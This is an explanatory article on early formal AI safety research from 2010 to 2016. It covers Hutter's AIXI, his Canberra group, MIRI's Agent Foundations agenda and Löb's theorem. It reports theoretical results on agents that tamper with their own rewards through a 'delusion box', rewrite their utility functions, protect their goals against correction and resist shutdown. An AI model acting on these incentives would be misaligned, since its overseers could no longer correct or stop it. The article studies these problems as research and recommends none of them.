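# Research groups and venues behind early formal AI safety papers, 2010–2016

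## The mathematical agents that the papers studied

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. One branch concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to perform across the range of tasks that people can, and what it might do if its goals differed from those of its makers. Between 2010 and 2016 nobody had an AGI to experiment on, so a few dozen researchers studied the problem mathematically. They typically wrote formal safety papers, in which they defined an agent mathematically and proved or argued what its goals would make it do. In these papers, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts.

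Most of these researchers belonged to one of four groups or wrote regularly with someone who did. At the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, Marcus Hutter led a group that developed universal AI, his theory of an agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer program could reproduce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had a research agenda called Agent Foundations, which covered the theory of reliable reasoning and decision-making. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed at the University of Oxford, did a small amount of technical work on how people might teach a machine their values and interrupt it safely. DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, aimed to build AGI and hired several of the theorists.

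### Reward, utility and expectation

Many of the papers start from the same model, which Hutter (2003) laid out in detail in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. In each time cycle, the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment sends back a perception, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every other move. The agent's history is everything it has done and perceived so far, and its policy is the rule that turns that history into the next action. Reinforcement learning means learning to act in a way that collects as much reward as possible over time.

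Hutter explained that he had the environment supply the reward because people will eventually be the environment, and they will want to dictate to the agent what is good.

Standard reinforcement learning usually assumes that the current state of the world contains everything the agent needs to know, and often that the agent can recover from any mistake. Universal AI makes neither assumption. This matters a lot for safety because the mistakes people worry about most are irreversible.

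A utility function is more general than a reward. It assigns a number to every outcome or history, and the agent tries to make that number large. It is part of the agent, whereas a reward comes from outside through the agent's input channel. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) give each history a utility between 0 and 1 and add these utilities up over time, shrinking later ones by a discount factor. Reinforcement learning is then the special case in which the utility of a history equals the last reward received.

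If a cleaning robot's owner rewards it by pressing a button, the robot gets the same reward for anything that gets the button pressed as it does for cleaning. A utility function can refer to what the robot did as well as what it sensed, so its designers can at least try to rule out rewarding the robot for something other than cleaning. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner has the goal of maximizing expected reward, which is not a goal people have.

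An agent seldom knows what an action will lead to, so it calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 50% chance of a utility of 10, and otherwise 0, has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain utility of 4. An agent that knows the true probabilities can in principle work out the best action, however long the arithmetic takes. The hard case is an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world.

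### A weight for every possible world

Hutter's answer drew on the 1960s work of Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction. Hutter treated each possible environment as a computer program that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards. He kept every program that fit the history so far, but gave more weight to shorter ones. The Solomonoff prior gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, the chance that ℓ tosses of a fair coin would spell it out. Each extra bit halves the weight, so short programs dominate the total, as Hutter notes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009).

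AIXI is the agent that plans with these weights. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line, which is easier to follow when cut in two. Let *x*<sub>t</sub> be the perception in cycle *t*, that is, an observation together with a reward *r*<sub>t</sub>. The first piece gives a weight *W* to one possible course of events, and the second uses *W* to choose the action in cycle *k*:

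$$W = \sum_{q\,:\;U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,x_1 \dots x_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \; \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \; \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \; W \cdot (r_k + \dots + r_m)$$

The letter *q* stands for a program and *U* for a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The sum in the first formula adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>m</sub>, would produce exactly this string of observations and rewards. The result, *W*, measures how plausible that future is. The second formula is easiest to read from the right. The round bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle, *k*, to the end of the agent's life, *m*, which is multiplied by *W*.

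The terms further left represent planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might send back, and each "max" picks the best action in reply. The two alternate because the agent will see each perception before it has to choose again. A chess program similarly considers its own best move, then the opponent's, then its own, but here an average over possible worlds replaces the opponent's move. The "arg max" at the front means that the agent performs the action with the best expected result.

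For example, suppose one cycle remains, the agent can take action A or B, and only two programs still fit the history.

| Program | Weight | Reward for A | Reward for B | Weighted A | Weighted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits long | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 5 bits long | 1/32 = 0.03125 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| Total | | | | 0.125 | 0.3125 |

The agent picks B because the prize is large enough to outweigh its low probability. Rescaling the weights to add up to one gives probabilities of 80% and 20%, so B will most likely earn the agent nothing.

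With two cycles left, the alternation starts to matter. Whichever action the agent tries first, it learns from the reward which program is running and can adapt. Suppose it opens with B. If the 3-bit program is true, it gets 0, switches to A and gets 1. If the 5-bit program is true, it stays with B and gets 10 twice. The weighted total is 0.125 × 1 + 0.03125 × 20, or 0.75. Opening with A gives 0.5625. An agent that had to commit to B twice in advance would score only 0.625, so the chance to change course is worth 0.125. AIXI learns only by dropping programs from the sum when the history contradicts them. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, compare the agent to an ideal scientist for this reason.

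The example also shows a weakness, which is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, that is, on the choice of *U*. If the second program were 7 bits long instead of 5, its weight would fall to 1/128, B would be worth about 0.078, and the agent would pick A. The usual defence is that any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length, so the choice of *U* changes program lengths by at most a constant. In this example, though, a difference of two bits is enough to reverse the decision.

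Jan Leike, who wrote his doctoral thesis on AIXI under Hutter, told the Future of Life Institute in *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, because everything depends on the machine in its definition. A narrower claim still holds. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues state in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent earns more expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, if the average uses AIXI's own weights, though another agent may well do better in a given environment.

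### An agent that nobody can run

AIXI cannot be computed. It would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which would run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but no one could tell when it had settled. The planning alone would be too much for a real machine. With two actions and two possible perceptions per cycle, looking just 20 cycles ahead involves about a trillion possible futures.

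By 2003, Hutter had a reduced version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a length *l* and a running time *t*. He argued that it outperforms every other agent within the same limits. Its computation time grows as *t* · 2<sup>l</sup>, so for programs of only 100 bits the second factor is around 10<sup>30</sup>. MC-AIXI-CTW, a cruder approximation that samples futures instead of searching them all, did run. It learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules, which was impressive for 2011 but far from AGI.

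Leike attributes the use of AIXI in safety theory partly to timing. He came across it in 2012, before the success of deep learning, when no one could say what approach might lead to AGI. AIXI could not be run, but researchers could prove things about it regardless of how AGI would eventually be engineered. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau give a more technical reason in a footnote to *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They say that only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes it a useful bound on what computable agents can do. Studying an agent with unlimited computing power also rules out lack of intelligence as a cause of bad behaviour. If such an agent does something its designers would hate, the fault must lie in its goal or set-up, and a more intelligent agent with the same goal would not fix it.

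Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, and Bill Hibbard made the general case for this work in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2014. They compared the work to early astronautics and to Turing's description of computers years before anyone built one. They answered the complaint that theorems about an impossible machine are worthless by arguing that computable variants of AIXI exist for worlds with a finite amount of information, and that the safety results they reviewed did not depend on infinite computation.

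That deals with the infinity, but it does not show that a real system, built differently and with far less computing power, would behave the same way. Muehlhauser and Hibbard conceded that some experts thought approximating AIXI was an unpromising way to reach human-level AI. Leike later moved to experiments. He still found AIXI helpful for thinking about where the field was heading, but thought he had got lost in technical details that are needed for a publishable paper but don't apply to real systems. Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Hutter, still treat AIXI as the best understood limit of machine intelligence, though they grant that modern AI arguably did not develop mainly from its theory.

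### Tampering, self-modification and shutdown

Defining the agent as an equation turned vague worries about it into problems that researchers could work on. In 2012, Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and listed what one would want to know before releasing it: whether it would take drugs (meaning hack its own reward), threaten its teacher to get more reward, improve itself, or commit suicide. He had only guesses for most of the answers.

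The original AIXI formula could not settle all the safety questions, because it treats the agent as separate from its environment. The agent sends actions and receives perceptions, but nothing in the environment can affect its code. Researchers therefore changed the model, usually one part at a time, and worked out the consequences. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists variants for agents that modify themselves, change their own observations, copy themselves or share a world with other agents of the same kind.

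Reward tampering is the simplest case. Ring and Orseau placed a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent, which the agent can program to rewrite its own inputs. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to such a box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than *P*, since the box can deliver a steady reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth less than *P* · *r* + (1 − *P*), even if every world without a box gives the maximum reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when *P* passes 1/(2 − *r*), which is two thirds if *r* is one half.

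Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had an explicit goal instead of a reward, but its utility depended only on what it observed, and it used the delusion box too. An agent that aimed to predict its inputs correctly did the same. Only an agent that sought knowledge of its environment had a reason to avoid the box.

Hutter had guessed that AIXI would probably not take drugs, because an addict dies early and so collects little reward. Ring and Orseau also considered death, by letting the environment overwrite the agent's code. They argued, for a simplified case, that the best reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. It keeps using the box and protects its own code. They called their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, which is appropriate because several rest on special cases or on the expectation that a learning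 agent will resemble a fully informed one.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that an agent would not rewrite its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it. Everitt and colleagues tested this argument by letting each action also choose the agent's next policy or its next utility function. In their example, a designer sets an agent to play chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1, which gives it a perfect score whatever happens on the board.

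The agent will send the command if it judges future events by the utility function it will have at the time. If it judges them by its present utility function, it can foresee that its successor would no longer try to win, so it will not send the command. Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification is harmless if the agent uses its present utility function and also anticipates how a modification would change its later behaviour. Omohundro's argument therefore holds for agents of that design, but a careless designer could easily build another kind.

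Shutdown was a harder problem. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), by three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, gave that name to an agent's willingness to let its designers correct it or shut it down. An ordinary utility maximizer lacks this willingness. It can't advance its goal once it is off, so it has an incentive to keep people away from the off button. Rewarding it for shutting down creates the opposite problem, since the agent may then have an incentive to get the button pressed. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the work, described the task as finding a utility function that makes the agent shut down safely when someone presses the button and gives it no incentive to prevent or cause the press. None of the candidates the four researchers examined met every condition.

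## Marcus Hutter's universal AI group in Lugano and Canberra

Hutter developed universal AI in Switzerland and later continued the work in Australia. He studied physics and computer science in Munich and joined IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute in Lugano, in 2000. At first he worked mostly alone. ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus*, which covers the larger machine learning conferences and journals, lists 10 papers from 2001 to 2003, and he was the only author of nine. Of the 11 it lists from the next three years, he wrote nine with co-authors. Most of these papers were about prediction, for example how quickly a predictor based on Solomonoff's ideas converges on the truth.

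One co-author was Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had worked as a software engineer and went back to university in 2003 to take a doctorate under Hutter. By December 2007 Hutter had moved to ANU and NICTA, an Australian research centre for information technology, while Legg was still in Lugano. That year Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took well-known informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted their essential features and turned them into a formula:

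$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here π is an agent's policy, μ is an environment, *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that reproduces μ, and *V* is the agent's expected total reward in μ. The agent's intelligence is the average of *V* over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. A chess program scores close to zero because it does well in one environment and fails in nearly all the others. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximizes the same weighted sum.

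### Legg's thesis

Legg built on this measure in his doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), which he defended in Lugano on 17 June. According to the defence notice from the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI), *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Hutter was his research advisor and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network pioneer at IDSIA, was co-advisor. The other committee members were Fernando Pedone and Matthias Hauswirth of USI and Marco Wiering of Utrecht University.

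Legg's thesis treats AIXI as a model of a superintelligent machine and asks how closely a computable algorithm could approach it. He showed that very powerful prediction algorithms have to be complex. Such algorithms exist, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents anyone from proving that a particular algorithm is one of them. Legg also developed a version of temporal difference learning, a method in which an agent improves its predictions by comparing each with the next. His version set its own learning rate and clearly outperformed the standard one in several experiments.

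Legg left the consequences of superintelligence to the end of his doctoral thesis. The abstract lists last, among the open issues, whether the "big picture implications" of such machines deserve more study, and USI described the closing discussion as speculative. Neither the abstract nor USI's description uses the word "risk", but *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Legg as calling superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century". The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed MIRI), which was concerned about that risk, awarded him a $10,000 prize after his doctorate, according to *Machine super intelligence 31st October* (2009), the announcement of a talk he gave.

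### A learning theory group

Between 2010 and 2016, Hutter's students and postdocs in Canberra included Tor Lattimore, Peter Sunehag, Jan Leike, Mayank Daswani, Daniel Filan and Tom Everitt. They mostly worked on learning theory, the mathematics of how well and how quickly an agent or a predictor can learn. ML Anthology has 29 papers by Hutter from those seven years, and he wrote 21 of them with at least one of these six. Sixteen appeared at ALT and COLT, two learning theory conferences. One appeared at ICML and none at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the big general conferences. Judging by the titles, none of the 29 was about safety.

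| Co-author | Papers with Hutter, 2010–2016 | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Lattimore | 9 | How fast general agents can learn; discounting |
| Sunehag | 8 | Rational and optimistic agents; summarizing long histories |
| Leike | 7 | Whether AIXI is computable, and in what sense it is optimal |
| Daswani | 2 | Reinforcement learning from whole histories |
| Filan | 1 | Predictors that favour fast programs |
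| Everitt | 0 | |

The table counts papers with several of these co-authors more than once. Everitt's zero is misleading because ML Anthology leaves out the AGI conferences. He and Hutter had two safety papers at the 2016 AGI conference, one on self-modification and one on agents that tamper with their own evidence. Even so, safety was a small part of the group's work.

The learning theory turned out to be useful for safety, though. Everitt and colleagues used a result of Lattimore and Hutter about discounting to prove that a best policy exists for their agents. They also cited Leike and Hutter's warning that an agent like AIXI may explore too little and get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. One remedy was Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike, Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Hutter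 had just shown that this works in very general environments. Two of the 29 papers were also about knowledge-seeking agents, which Ring and Orseau had found to have a reason to avoid the delusion box.

The group took up safety as an explicit subject gradually. *Can intelligence explode* (Hutter, 2012) responded to an article on the singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers, and discussed what superintelligent machines would mean for the diversity and value of life. That paper was philosophical, and in the same year Hutter could only guess whether an AIXI robot would hack its own reward. By 2016 the group was proving theorems about such questions. The self-modification paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of locally run meetings on MIRI's research problems.

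### Two ways for an agent to rewrite itself

In Everitt and colleagues' model of policy modification, each action has two parts. The first might be a chess move, and the second is the name of the policy that the agent will follow from the next cycle on. Computer programs are the natural names. Some policies must remain unnamed, because a policy specifies a response to every possible history, and histories include the agent's earlier choices of policy. If the agent could choose any policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself.

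In their model of utility modification, the second part of the action picks a new utility function, and the agent's future self then does whatever scores best on it. This allows the same behaviour as picking a new policy directly, because for any policy, there is a utility function that assigns maximum utility to following it and zero to departing from it.

The definition covers accidents as well as deliberate reprogramming. A Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer has changed its future policy, just like a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code. Ordinary learning doesn't count, because an agent whose behavior changes with experience still follows one fixed rule for turning histories into actions.

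### What each agent does when offered a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues compared three formulas for the value of an action, which look like this with some of the notation removed:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{t} + \gamma V_t^{\pi}\,\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{t} + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\,\right]$$

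The symbol 𝔼 stands for the expected value, γ for the discount factor and *V* for the value of everything after the present cycle. The agent's present utility function is *u*<sub>t</sub>, and *u*<sub>t+1</sub> is the one it will have after the action. The policy by which the agent plans to act is π, and π<sub>t+1</sub> is the one that the action installs. The subscript *t* on *V* means that the agent still scores later events by its present utility function.

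A hedonistic agent scores each future event by the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that it will keep following its current plan however it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts what its modified self would actually do.

Suppose the chess-playing agent that can replace its utility function with the constant 1 has a discount factor γ of 0.9 and earns an average of 0.5 per cycle if it keeps playing properly. Its discounted total is then 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If it makes the replacement along with its next move, it still earns 0.5 in this cycle. After that, it has no incentive to play well and earns, say, 0.1 per cycle by its original utility function.

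| Agent | Its value for carrying on | Its value for the rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites itself |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Carries on |

The hedonistic agent counts a perfect score in every cycle, for a total of 10. Under the original utility function, the rewrite is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 whichever agent performs it, but only the realistic agent calculates its value this way.

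Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, choosing the constant 1 as its utility function is always an optimal policy, because this gives it the maximum utility in every cycle. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving that utility, and it may be hard for people to stop. In a milder case, it doesn't mind if they shut it down. The ignorant agent has no incentive to modify itself, but it is indifferent between modifications that leave its present action in the world the same. It might wreck its own circuits because it can't foresee the effect.

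The third theorem is the main one. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would make a bad choice after one particular perception. Every perception has some chance of occurring in the model, so installing the successor has strictly lower expected value than keeping the original policy, and the agent rejects the successor. The same argument applies to each later cycle.

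In that sense, all of the realistic agent's optimal policies are "essentially non-modifying". The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster while behaving the same. It may also install a policy that would act badly in some situation, but only if that situation can't arise under the policy it is following.

Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in 2012, that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The table shows why this isn't enough. For the ignorant agent, carrying on and the rewrite are both optimal, and the formula gives it no reason to prefer carrying on. Hibbard's guarantee requires that the agent modify itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues ruled out harmful changes however the agent breaks ties. They also proved that an optimal policy exists, which Hibbard had assumed.

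### What the theorem assumes

Everitt and colleagues called it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since the realistic formula is expected utility measured by the original standard. The result relies on some strong assumptions, which limit how reassuring it is.

The first policy has to be exactly optimal. A real machine could only approximate an optimal policy, and if it slightly misjudged a successor, it might install one that made worse mistakes. The agent must also know in advance what each modification would do to it. Everitt and colleagues considered this unrealistic and called an agent that learns these consequences an important next step.

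The model also assumes that modifications don't change what the agent expects to perceive, given its actions in the world, or how it scores a history. This excludes a world that reacts to the agent's code, such as one where a rival can read it. The model also covers only changes the agent makes to itself. A realistic chess player won't change its utility function, but it might hack the program that reports the results, and its unchanged utility function would then be scoring false information.

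As a conservative simplification, the model lets the agent make any available modification at any time, which gives it more opportunities than a real machine would have. The model also needs no penalty for self-modification in the utility function, which is convenient because a designer would struggle to write a penalty that didn't also discourage useful changes.

A bigger problem is that, under the theorem, a realistic agent will protect its original utility function even if that function is wrong. It will resist designers who try to correct it, a problem that Soares and colleagues had described a year earlier. In some plans for value learning, the utility function changes as the agent finds out what people want. A realistic agent would then want to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers the utility it expects. The theorem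 also doesn't help designers choose a good utility function.

### Universal AI since 2016

According to *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, Hutter postponed plans for doctoral scholarships and a postdoc position in 2018 and moved to DeepMind in London in 2019, though he remains an honorary professor at ANU. His safety work continued and reached more prominent venues. The safety literature review with Everitt and Gary Lea appeared in 2018 at IJCAI, a major AI conference. It is the first paper with "safety" in its title in ML Anthology's list of his work. He then wrote *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) with Michael K. Cohen, and *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025) with Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

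The theory has moved somewhat closer to how working systems are built. AIXI plans by searching through all possible futures. In 2023 Hutter and seven colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which instead learns to predict its own future actions and picks the best next action given those predictions. They proved that it converges to AIXI. The game-playing program AlphaZero similarly learns a policy from the results of its searches.

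In *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, Hutter also lists a 2024 textbook he wrote with David Quarel and Elliot Catt, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The book is about 500 pages long, is suitable for late undergraduates, and includes algorithms for readers to program. Its last part discusses whether people can build superintelligent agents, whether they inevitably will, and what might follow. Legg had ended his thesis with similar questions 16 years earlier.

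By 2024, Hutter treated safety as a main use of the theory. That November he gave a keynote called "ASI Safety via AIXI" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) at the first Australian AI Safety Forum. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* lists the University of Sydney as the venue. Hutter argued that very intelligent agents would pursue their goals and could be dangerous unless those goals matched people's. He said researchers could study this rigorously using AIXI and its variants, and he presented some solutions as well as problems.

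Hutter's website announced a Universal AI Community Hub in 2025, and that November he gave two lectures on the theory at the University of Sydney. In 2026 he co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*. A bibliography titled *Marcus Hutter*, which lists at least 253 of his papers, includes two from 2025 that address old gaps in the theory. One extends earlier work on how agents like AIXI can reason about one another. The other, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, concerns AIXI's separation from its world, which Everitt and colleagues had partly removed in 2016.

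## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's turn to mathematics

Unlike Hutter's students, who came to safety from learning theory, MIRI's staff had worried about dangerous AI for about ten years before they published much mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organization in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that can keep improving itself without losing humane values.

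From about 2006, most of the institute's work was outreach. It ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference, and Less Wrong, a website where many people read Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. In the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser counted only three "somewhat technical" papers from 2000 to 2012, including Dewey's *Learning What to Value*.

### Why mathematics

The change began in mid-2012, when Singularity University, a training company in California, offered to buy the Summit. According to the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute then provisionally decided to do less outreach if the sale went through. The sale closed in December. The institute's rationality training courses had already moved to a separate organization, and Muehlhauser told supporters in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* that it was time to "pivot to research".

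The sale also required the institute to change its name, to avoid confusion with the buyer. Researchers told the institute they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, so it picked a bland one. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, as MIRI (2013) announced.

Muehlhauser and his colleagues spent the next three months deciding what kind of research to do, with advice from more than 20 outsiders. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) explained why they chose mathematics. Strategic research, such as forecasting how AI might develop, was valuable, but it was hard to hire for because few people could do it well, and it relied on assumptions that many academics rejected. A mathematician could understand a clearly stated problem quickly and might work on it without caring about AI risk. When MIRI posted a draft result on its blog,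 the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

That October, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky gave a simpler reason. He said civilization was not solving the problem, so MIRI should gather people who could. He had little hope of handing safety results to a project that had built its AI without them. Muehlhauser granted that the quickest route to AGI was probably a jumble of machine learning and narrower methods, but thought a safe system would need a different design.

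Two others in the conversation had doubts. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, or that safety had to be designed in from the start. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked why an AI would be dangerous just because nobody understood how its vision system worked internally. Yudkowsky replied that he was mostly happy with statistical learning for perception, but worried about the part of a system that rewrites the system, where one error could permanently change its goals.

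### Workshops, hires and reports

Before hiring anyone, MIRI tested its plan with a week-long workshop in Berkeley in November 2012, where Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász worked on a single problem. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The four found a partial way around this limit, in which a system assigns probabilities to its own sentences and can describe those probabilities to any desired precision, though never exactly. Five more workshops followed in 2013.

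| Workshop | Participants | Length | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 4 | 1 week | Probabilities for a system's own sentences |
| April 2013 | 12 | 3 weeks | As many open problems as possible |
| July 2013 | 8 | 1 week | Agents that reason about themselves |
| September 2013 | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory |
| November 2013, in Oxford | 11 | 1 week | Agents that reason about themselves |
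| December 2013 | 13 | 1 week | The same, with seven technical reports |

The 2013 workshops drew 35 different researchers, 15 of whom had doctorates. Only three were assistant professors or higher, and almost all were under 30. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people, who would know related results and be better at writing papers for peer review. MIRI had published little Friendly AI research before 2013. He judged that it published about as much that year as in all its previous years, which he said wasn't surprising.

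MIRI also used the workshops to evaluate potential hires. At the end of 2013 it had four operations staff and one full-time researcher, Yudkowsky. Benja Fallenstein, who had studied mathematics in Vienna, and Nate Soares, a Google employee, joined in 2014. Soares had worked through textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses before attending the December workshop. In *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director, Nate Soares*, he wrote that he had produced a dozen papers in a little over a year, half of them as main author. He succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in June 2015. By 2016 Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor and Scott Garrabrant had joined the research staff.

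MIRI published much of this work as technical reports on its own website and as forum posts. LaVictoire, for example, expanded his notes from a MIRIx workshop talk into a primer, *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, and shared it on a forum. Publishing this way was fast, but Muehlhauser reported that the strong researchers he approached often complained that MIRI's work was too informal, or too unclear to be worth the effort.

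### The Agent Foundations agenda

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained that the group wanted to learn how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent help its designers correct their mistakes. The group chose problems that people could make progress on without an AGI and that ordinary AI research might not solve. It left out program verification because plenty of people already worked on it.

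Soares and Fallenstein wanted an idealized description of a reliable agent, like the one Claude Shannon gave for a chess player. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because a position doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could do it, by searching a tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody could search the whole tree, but the idea explained what practical chess programs were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that engineering often comes before theory, but thought this was too dangerous when mistakes could cost lives.

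AIXI fell short of the description they wanted because it is separate from its environment. An agent that is part of the world can only be in a world that contains it, but Solomonoff's weights for programs don't take this into account. Soares and Fallenstein called the problem of learning in such a world naturalized induction. They also asked how an agent could keep track of its goal when its model of the world changed. For example, a designer might define diamond by its arrangement of atoms, but an agent that models the world with quantum physics still has to work out which parts of its model correspond to atoms.

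Decision theory raised another difficulty, because a deterministic program takes exactly one action and so can compare its options only by considering what would happen if it did something it won't do. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard causal reasoning recommends defection. But the copies always choose alike, and both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory general rule for such cases, especially those in which the other program behaves the same way only 98% of the time.

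The agenda also covered logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. For example, an agent may have the complete design of a complicated machine but no time to work out what the machine will do. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The remaining topics were corrigibility, value learning and Vingean reflection, which is the study of how an agent can reason about a more intelligent agent.

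### An agent that cannot trust its twin

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent could predict exactly what its modified self would do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already studied agents without that ability in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 20,000-word paper that Yudkowsky posted in June 2013. They argued that if an agent could work out all its successor's actions in advance, the successor would not be more intelligent, so the agent has to approve its successor on general grounds. They called an agent that approves a similar successor, which approves another, and so on, a tiling agent, because the pattern repeats like tiles.

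Soares explained the problem in his *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Suppose a parent agent reasons in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of proof strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It acts only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that uses T and follows the same rule.

The parent can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will perform an action only if T proves the action safe. But it needs to prove that the successor will perform an action only if the action *is* safe. That requires the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe". Anyone who relies on T would presumably accept this principle, but T can't prove it for all actions without also proving that every action is safe.

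The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ. This means T can prove that its proofs of a statement would be correct only when it can already prove the statement.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which means "if T proves L, then φ is true". Kurt Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence in the language of arithmetic. In the table, □ means "T proves that" and → means "implies".

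| Step | What T proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | This is the assumption |
| 2 | L → (□L → φ) | This is what L states |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | T can apply its rules of proof to step 2 |
| 4 | □L → □□L | If T proves something, it can prove that it does |
| 5 | □L → □φ | From steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □L → φ | From steps 5 and 1 |
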